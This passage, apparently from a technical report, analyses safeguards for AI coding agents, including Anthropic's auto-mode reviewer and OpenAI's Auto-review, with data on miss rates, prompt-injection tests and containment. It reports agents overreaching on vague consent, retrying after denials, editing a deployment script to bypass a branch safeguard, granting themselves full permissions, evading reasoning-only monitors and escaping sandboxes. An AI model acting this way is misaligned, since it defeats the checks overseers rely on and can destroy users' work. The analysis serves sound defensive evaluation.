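On the real tool calls, the second stage cleared about 810 of the 850 false alarms. It also wrongly cleared 39 of the 982 synthetic leaks caught by the first stage, and about five of the overreaching actions. This is a good trade when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 actions were overreaching, the first stage alone would block about nine of them and about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would block about eight of the overreaching actions and only 40 harmless ones.

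The 17% is the most informative of these figures because it comes from actions a Claude agent really attempted. However, the sample contained only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, since Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

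Anthropic judged the 17% against what users did before. A reviewer that catches most overreach is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all permission checks, but Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully read every request.

### Treating vague consent as permission

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server and can destroy other people's work. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that single approval as a general one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every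 change did more harm than good.

Vague instructions mislead agents as well. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested several agents and models on harmless but incomplete instructions for running software systems, and found that they consistently acted on the wrong target or did more than the user intended. The same vague instruction can therefore lead the agent to overreach and the reviewer to approve it.

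Anthropic's current rules deal with consent in more detail. Anthropic divides them into four levels:

- Hard denials, such as the rule against leaking data, apply whatever the user says in the conversation.
- Soft denials cover destructive actions that the user is allowed to authorise.
- Exceptions override soft denials for routine cases.
- A user's explicit instruction overrides any remaining soft denial, but only if it describes the exact action.

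Under these rules, the agent may force-push a branch if the user asked it to force-push that branch, but not if the user only asked it to "clean up the repo". An approval normally covers one action. In the mailbox assistant, an instruction naming the payee and amount would authorise a payment to a new account, but "deal with the bills" would not.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have looked at it. The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation before each decision. If the application shortens a long conversation and drops the message, the reviewer can no longer see the limit. Limits that have to hold should therefore be fixed rules, which the application enforces before the reviewer is involved.

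### What happens after a denial

After a denial, the agent receives the reason, which in most sessions is now just the name of the rule the action broke. The agent then looks for a safer approach, and it has instructions not to work around the block.

After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These limits matter because a hijacked agent can keep trying. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% after three attempts and 88% after 20. The real risk is probably lower, because repeated attempts at the same action tend to get the same verdict. Even so, a reviewer with no limit on retries would be much weaker than its miss rate suggests.

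In March, Anthropic's system ended an unattended session that reached either limit. Anthropic says the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. An overnight job no longer fails because of a few false positives, but a hijacked agent gets more attempts. A developer building a similar system for payments would do better to end the session.

Claude Code blocks an action when the reviewer returns no verdict. If Anthropic's server is reviewing the session, the application can stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets the action run by default when its reviewer returns no verdict.

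### The August 2026 results

Anthropic tested auto mode in several other ways before making it the default. In one of these tests, the experiment with 1,053 paid testers described earlier, the reviewer blocked 937 of the planted dangerous commands (89%), and the share it blocked stayed level as sessions grew longer.

Anthropic reports that the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. The commands that the reviewer missed were therefore also harder for people to recognise. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a tester would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

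The second test was a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another set secret. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

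On the secret attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the changes did more than block the particular attacks Apollo had shared. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The overall figure makes the reviewer look slightly better than it is, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. It also isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

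### Why flagged sessions are hard to compare

Third, among flagged sessions from real use, serious unrequested harm was less common under auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic found this gap at every severity level it tested.

These sessions had all triggered a flag, so they aren't a random sample, and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged too. Suppose manual and auto mode each produced 10 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total. If Anthropic's systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. This could happen if blocked attempts often caused a flag. Anthropic didn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the total they came from.

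The two groups probably also did different work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's own account of three customers, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious harm. The comparison therefore gives auto mode some support, but can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

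Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false positives alone could explain it. At the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. To know whether the denials were useful, Gusto would have to check how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

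### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox that lets it read files, edit the project and run local commands without internet access. To do anything outside those limits, it has to request approval. With Auto-review turned on, a second Codex agent, rather than the user, answers the request.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 with no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

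The two products differ most in what the reviewer receives, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and other calls that need approval |
| Tool results | Removed | Included where relevant |
| The agent's prose | Removed | Messages shown to the user are included, hidden reasoning is not |
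| Limit on denials | Three in a row, or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user, or continues if unattended | Stops the turn |

OpenAI's reviewer can trace where a value came from and look up missing facts by itself, though it rarely does the latter. But text written by an attacker can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. No published test compares the two designs with the same model and attacks, so it isn't clear which gives better protection overall.

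In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added injections meant to delete or alter data, the denial rate for injections dropped to 90.2%. OpenAI considers most of the additional missed actions too minor to block. These rates are higher than the 83% implied by Anthropic's 52 cases, but synthetic examples are often easier to recognise than real ones.

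OpenAI measured usability by giving the reviewer requests that its staff had already approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% may not all be errors, because people approve some things they shouldn't.

After a denial, a user can approve one retry of the exact action. The request goes back to the reviewer with that approval, and the reviewer can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action. When routine actions cause too many requests, OpenAI advises developers to adjust the sandbox to cover them instead of making the reviewer more lenient.

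Auto-review protects only people who use it. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). Usually, the model had mistakenly deleted the user's home directory instead of a temporary one.

### The objection that both models share blind spots

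If the agent and the reviewer are similar models, whatever convinces the agent that an action is acceptable may convince the reviewer too. Most published tests provide little evidence about this problem, because the researchers wrote the dangerous actions themselves. Anthropic's 52 cases are an exception, because a Claude model chose the actions. Another Claude model reviewed them and missed 17%, three times its miss rate on synthetic leaks. Shared blind spots could explain part of the difference, but so could the vague consent in many of the real cases, which made them harder for any reviewer to judge.

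Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on each other than their individual scores suggest.

The amount of overlap makes a large difference to what a second check is worth. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If two reviewers have error rates *a* and *b*, they can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong alone. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at a rate of *a* × *b*. With a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the rate is

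*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

The models' answers in the study had a correlation of 0.25. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of harmful actions would both miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 3.25% if their misses had that correlation. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but the models still shared some errors. The study used fixed claims, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller when models review an agent's actions.

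How strictly a model reviews an action depends partly on how it receives the action. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same actions in different positions in a conversation. Models were more lenient when an action appeared as part of their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just carried out the leak itself. Giving the models more time to reason didn't reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect on its ratings.

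A developer can avoid most of this bias by asking for the verdict in a new conversation, even from the same model. Separate reviewers like those in Claude Code and Codex are much safer in this respect than an agent that grades its own last step. Trębacz and colleagues add that training rewards an agent for finishing the task, which gives it a reason to treat approval as an obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether to approve the action.

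Switching to a different model doesn't fix blind spots that come from missing information. Wu and colleagues, who built the Caper system described earlier, ran Claude Code's auto mode with two models from other companies, GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. Of 682 coding tasks with various hidden risks, 14.8% ended in harm. With no approval step, the same agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks, though it ran in a simpler application. When a tool inside the project concealed the harm, the rate under auto mode was 62.7%, because a command that runs such a tool looks harmless.

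Wu and colleagues then kept both models and gave the reviewer Caper's report on each command. Harm fell to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and 6.9% on the second. A stricter reviewer would not have achieved this. In a related test, a reviewer that had the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that used the same commands as the dangerous ones without the report, and 1.0% with it. These experiments tested auto mode's design rather than Anthropic's product, which uses different models, but any reviewer that has only the text of a command will face the same difficulty.

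Fixed rules can catch dangerous actions that both the agent and the reviewer miss, though they miss some too. In auto mode, if Claude Code recognises a command in a terminal session that would delete the user's home directory or the whole disk, it asks the user instead of leaving the decision to the reviewer. It refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't designed to stop an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could make harmful requests look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox. Developers can also have a model read the agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent. Anthropic treats this as a complement to reviewing actions, since each can catch things the other misses. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it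 to try. The company now also monitors for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools.

### Changes since the October 2026 rollout

Auto mode has quickly become the normal way to use Claude Code. When it launched in March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called it a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August it became the default on most individual and team plans, and on October 22 Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. By late November it was the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms, having checked the software on November 12. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations using Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

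The reviewer has also changed since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and for many sessions Anthropic's servers carry out the review. The list of blocked actions has grown to include, for example, disabling a security test and approving the agent's own code changes. The March error rates of 0.4% and 17% therefore describe an older version. The current one may well be better, but developers shouldn't assume those rates still apply.

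In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some of its customers also don't let auto mode approve what the agent sends to other people. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro switches to manual approval before the agent sends a code review to a colleague, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to others.

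Users in auto mode can still require their own approval for certain commands by writing an "ask" rule, which takes effect before the reviewer is consulted. The rule matches the opening words of a command, so Anthropic warns that it will miss the same command written in a different form. For a more reliable check, developers can add code that inspects the full command before it runs.

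## Testing the safeguards together with the model

To find out how much a detector, a reviewer or a person adds to a well-trained model, a developer has to test the whole application with each safeguard on and off. The error rate of each safeguard doesn't show this, because the model may already resist the attacks that the safeguard catches, and two safeguards may miss the same attacks.

### How an on-and-off test works

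The developer runs the same attacks and ordinary tasks with the same model, instructions and tools, changing only which safeguards are active. Two safeguards give four combinations to compare. This table uses invented numbers for a mailbox assistant that faces 1,000 attacks and then does 1,000 ordinary tasks.

| Safeguards on | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks finished | Approval requests in ordinary tasks |
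|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 950 | 0 |
| Detector | 22 | 941 | 0 |
| Confirmation gate | 12 | 948 | 310 |
| Both | 10 | 939 | 308 |

The detector stops 18 attacks by itself. Adding it when the gate is already on stops only two more attacks, and the assistant finishes nine fewer tasks. If one in 10,000 real tasks encountered an attack, the assistant would finish about 45,000 fewer tasks for each extra attack the detector stopped. A developer who had tested the detector only by itself would have greatly overestimated its value.

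During the test, approval requests should go to people, or to a program that approves harmful actions about as often as people do. A program that refuses every harmful action will make the gate look almost perfect. The test should also check what happened to the mailbox and the bank account, because a hijacked agent may not mention the attack in its closing message.

Tenten, a developer blog, recommends trying a new model on 20 to 50 representative tasks before giving it wider permissions. That is enough to expose common problems, but rare ones need a much larger test. If nothing goes wrong in 50 tasks, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

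OpenAI tested how often Auto-review denied forbidden and ordinary actions by its always-on agents, called dots. For the forbidden actions, it edited records of dots that its employees had used so that a permitted action became a forbidden one, for example by deleting the user's permission. It made 30 such records for each of six kinds of problem. For the ordinary actions, it replayed 5,000 unedited requests. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Because the tests used recorded actions, they can't show whether an agent would finish its task after a denial.

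### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test complete coding agents. Trajectory Labs used the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026, and ran 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as stealing data or money.

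| Agent | Attack success, safeguards off | Attack success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for all three |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

"Off" means that Claude Code skipped its permission checks and Codex had full access. "On" means auto mode and Auto-review.

In OpenAI's Codex, successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720, a reduction of about 69%. This is better evidence that an application-level safeguard works than the Claude result, because hardly any attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without auto mode. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that both successes occurred in the runs without it. The Claude result is still good evidence that these models resisted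 these attacks.

Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so every model faced attacks designed for a different one. Attacks adapted to each model would probably succeed more often. Trajectory Labs also gave both agents its own browser tools, so the tests excluded the protections in the two companies' browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as measuring the underlying models rather than every safeguard a product might have.

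The test also switched more than one safeguard at a time. Auto mode adds both a detector for incoming content and a reviewer for actions, so the test can't show which of them stopped an attack. Full access in Codex removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer. Anthropic didn't publish how many ordinary tasks the agents finished in each mode, so it is unknown how much the safeguards interfered with ordinary work. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have since released newer models.

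Zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike. If we count the 72 scenarios as the sample instead, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Neither limit covers types of attack that the scenarios left out.

### Auto-review and unintended actions

Safeguards can also prevent harm when there is no attacker. Tenten reports results from OpenAI's internal safety evaluation for computer use, which measures unintended behaviour rather than injection attacks. With Auto-review on, the rate of unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

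The reviewer removed about 80% of Sol's unintended behaviour but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra's remaining mistakes may be subtle ones that the reviewer also misses. The drop for Astra could also be due to chance, since Tenten doesn't give the number of tasks. In either case, Astra without Auto-review did better than Sol with it, so choosing the better model made more difference than adding the reviewer.

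OpenAI's confirmation policy likewise helped Sol much more than Astra, but its effect on Sol varied by type of action, so an overall rate isn't enough. OpenAI's system card reports that with the policy, Sol's rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero and its rate of weakening security fell from 8.1% to 1.9%, but its rate of disrupting services stayed about the same (0.8% without the policy and 1.0% with it).

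A safeguard can change which model looks safer. Sol had a slightly lower overall rate of unsafe outcomes than its cheaper sister model GPT-5.6 Luna without the policy (18.8% against 19.7%), but a slightly higher rate with it (8.0% against 7.2%). These gaps are small, but a developer choosing between similar models should test each with the safeguards it will have in the product.

### Attackers who keep trying

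Even a low success rate per attempt gives a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding eventually. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker who tries 200 times is about 98% likely to succeed at least once. A safeguard that halves the rate to 1% only lowers that chance to about 87%.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reported that the first attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had that chance, an attacker would be about 95% likely to succeed within 15 attempts and almost certain to within 200. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much more resistant than average. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%, so a persistent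 attacker still succeeded more often than not.

Newer models do better, but published results rarely include both repeated attempts and a comparison with safeguards off. For example, Gray Swan's 8.5% estimate for Astra over 15 attempts covers only a version with safeguards enabled.

The Trajectory Labs results come closer to a full comparison, but Anthropic published averages over attempts, not the number of scenarios in which an attack ever worked. Each scenario was attacked ten times, so the 42 successes against Codex with Auto-review could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios or as many as 42. An attacker with ten tries would therefore have succeeded in between 7% and 58% of scenarios. For the Claude models in auto mode, the figure is zero. However, the ten tries repeated the same attack, while a real attacker would learn from each failure.

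OpenAI's email test of dots included an attacker that learned from its failures, and none of the attacker's 2,638 attempts worked. Each attempt went to a fresh copy of the agent that had not received the earlier ones. Earlier attempts therefore could not make the agent more cautious, but the test also did not measure how much protection an application could gain by remembering failed attacks.

Keeping a record of detected attacks can be a large advantage. Suppose each attack email has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of triggering an alarm that permanently blocks the sender. The attacker's total chance of success is at most 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 2%, however many emails they send. Without the block, it would be 87% after 200 emails. An attacker with many addresses could get around the block, so the application would also have to recognise similar messages from new senders. The model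 can't do this by itself if each task starts with an empty history.

### Whether two layers add up

In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers and Claude Code's automated reviewer judged the same dangerous commands, so we can measure how much the two safeguards' mistakes overlap. The breakdown below is from Anthropic's figures.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
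| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The reviewer missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If their misses were independent, about 100 commands (0.110 × 0.864 = 9.5%) would have got past both, but 110 did.

That difference is most of what the testers could have added. If their misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would be expected to catch 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, but they caught six. The correlation between the two sets of misses was only about 0.09, but when the second check is weak, even a slight overlap can remove most of its value.

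The way the application combines the two verdicts matters even more. If either one can stop a command, together they stop 943 of the 1,053. The application could instead show the reviewer's objections to the user and let the user decide. If users refused as often as the testers did, this would stop only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both the reviewer and the testers rejected, slightly fewer than the testers stopped alone. A warning from the reviewer would probably make people more careful, but this experiment didn't test that.

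Claude Code's hard denials are difficult to override out of habit, because a user who wants to send code or secrets outside has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Why neither kind of defence replaces the other

In the Trajectory Labs test, Claude models without safeguards resisted attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with Auto-review. If one model lets through a hundred times as many attacks as another, a reviewer that stops 69% of them can't make up the difference. A developer should therefore start with a resistant model, even if the application will check the model's actions.

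A better-behaved model also makes the reviewer more effective. OpenAI tested how agents behave just after Auto-review has refused an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra never tried to get around a refusal. Sol also looked for a way around other barriers, such as an error message denying access, in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

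But Astra still needs checks on its actions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses, compared with 73 of Sol's, for serious misbehaviour that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's cases, the user wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed branch of the code, but a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch. Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception and then tried to use it. There was no injection, so training against injection wouldn't have helped, but an application-level rule would have if it was stored somewhere the agent couldn't edit.

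### When every check misses the attack

Detectors, reviewers and people only help if they detect a problem. Containment through sandboxes, narrow permissions and network limits reduces the damage even if the problem goes undetected.

Anthropic describes three actions that the reviewer blocked, all by agents working for its staff. A suitable limit could have stopped each action even if the reviewer had missed it.

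| What Claude tried to do | A limit that could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed | A network rule that allows uploads only to internal addresses |
| Stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete running training jobs | An account that can manage only the user's own jobs |
| Grant full administrative control when asked for read-only access to billing | An account that can't grant administrator rights |

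The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends considering an agent's abilities in combination. An attacker can steal private data most easily when an agent has access to that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The mailbox assistant has all three abilities. Its developer could remove one by letting it send email only to approved recipients. An attacker's message might still fool the assistant, but it couldn't send the user's private mail to the attacker.

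This wouldn't protect the electricity payment, which needs its own limit. If a thief could take $5,000 from the user's account, each strong attack would cost the user $10.50 on average at Astra's failure rate of 0.21%. With a $200 limit on payments, the average loss would be 42 cents. The limit doesn't change the attack success rate, so an on-and-off test that counted only successes would show no effect. The test should also record the damage from each successful attack.

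An enforced limit is also more dependable than an instruction. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. Clearer prohibitions reduced this to 2 of 500, and a network block could have prevented those two as well. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

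The same simulation showed a weakness in letting the model manage its own approvals. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An application avoids this problem by holding the action until it receives a real approval.

Containment can't stop harm within the permitted limits, such as a $150 payment to a thief when the limit is $200. Capable models may also be able to break it. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, including one of three proxies, which control outgoing network traffic. GPT-6 Sol, a weaker model, succeeded against one.

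Monitoring can help when a sandbox fails. In a separate OpenAI test, researchers told models to escape from deliberately vulnerable sandboxes and disable a monitoring program while doing ordinary coding work. Astra sometimes hid what it was doing from a monitor that read only its reasoning, but never from one that also read its actions and their results. OpenAI's monitor for customers runs alongside the agent rather than holding each action for approval, so it is better suited to ending an attack early than to preventing the first harmful action.

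### Official and industry advice

On May 1, 2026, government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and the other partners. The Frontier Model Forum published its brief a month later. Both documents recommend overlapping safeguards and limited access, but they differ on how much to let an agent do and how far to trust human approval.

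| Question | Government agencies | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks suit an agent? | Only low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive | It depends on the use, and skilled users may accept more risk |
| How useful are injection filters? | They can partly reduce many risks, as one layer of several | They lower the odds of an attack, but developers shouldn't rely on detection alone |
| When should a person approve? | Before high-impact actions, at points the designer or operator chooses | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, though people may click through without reading |
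| What should limit the agent? | The least access the task needs, isolation and short-lived credentials | Sandboxes, network limits and fewer dangerous combinations of abilities |

The test results give good support to the agencies' rule about who chooses the approval points. In another of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. OpenAI's confirmation policy only partly follows the rule, because the company writes the policy but the model decides when it applies.

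The Forum is more realistic about approval, warning that some kinds of human review may create an "illusion of oversight", which fits the low refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment. It suggests that people might supervise whole workflows and intervene only when an action is consequential, sensitive or uncertain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend approval checkpoints for actions where mistakes would be serious, such as sending data out of a network. An agent that browses the web sends data out constantly, so a developer who applied this advice literally would soon exhaust the user's attention.

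The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that several agents and a person approve high-risk ones. Using several agents could help, but copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same problems.

Neither document gives rates for how well its recommended layers work together. The agencies call for regular tests of whether an agent can get past each safeguard, including input filters and human review. They warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The Forum also notes that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark.

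A company that followed the agencies' advice would let the mailbox assistant sort mail that isn't sensitive but not pay bills. The Forum's approach could allow payments if the developer weighs the risk against the convenience, for example by allowing only payees the user has already saved and setting a low spending limit.
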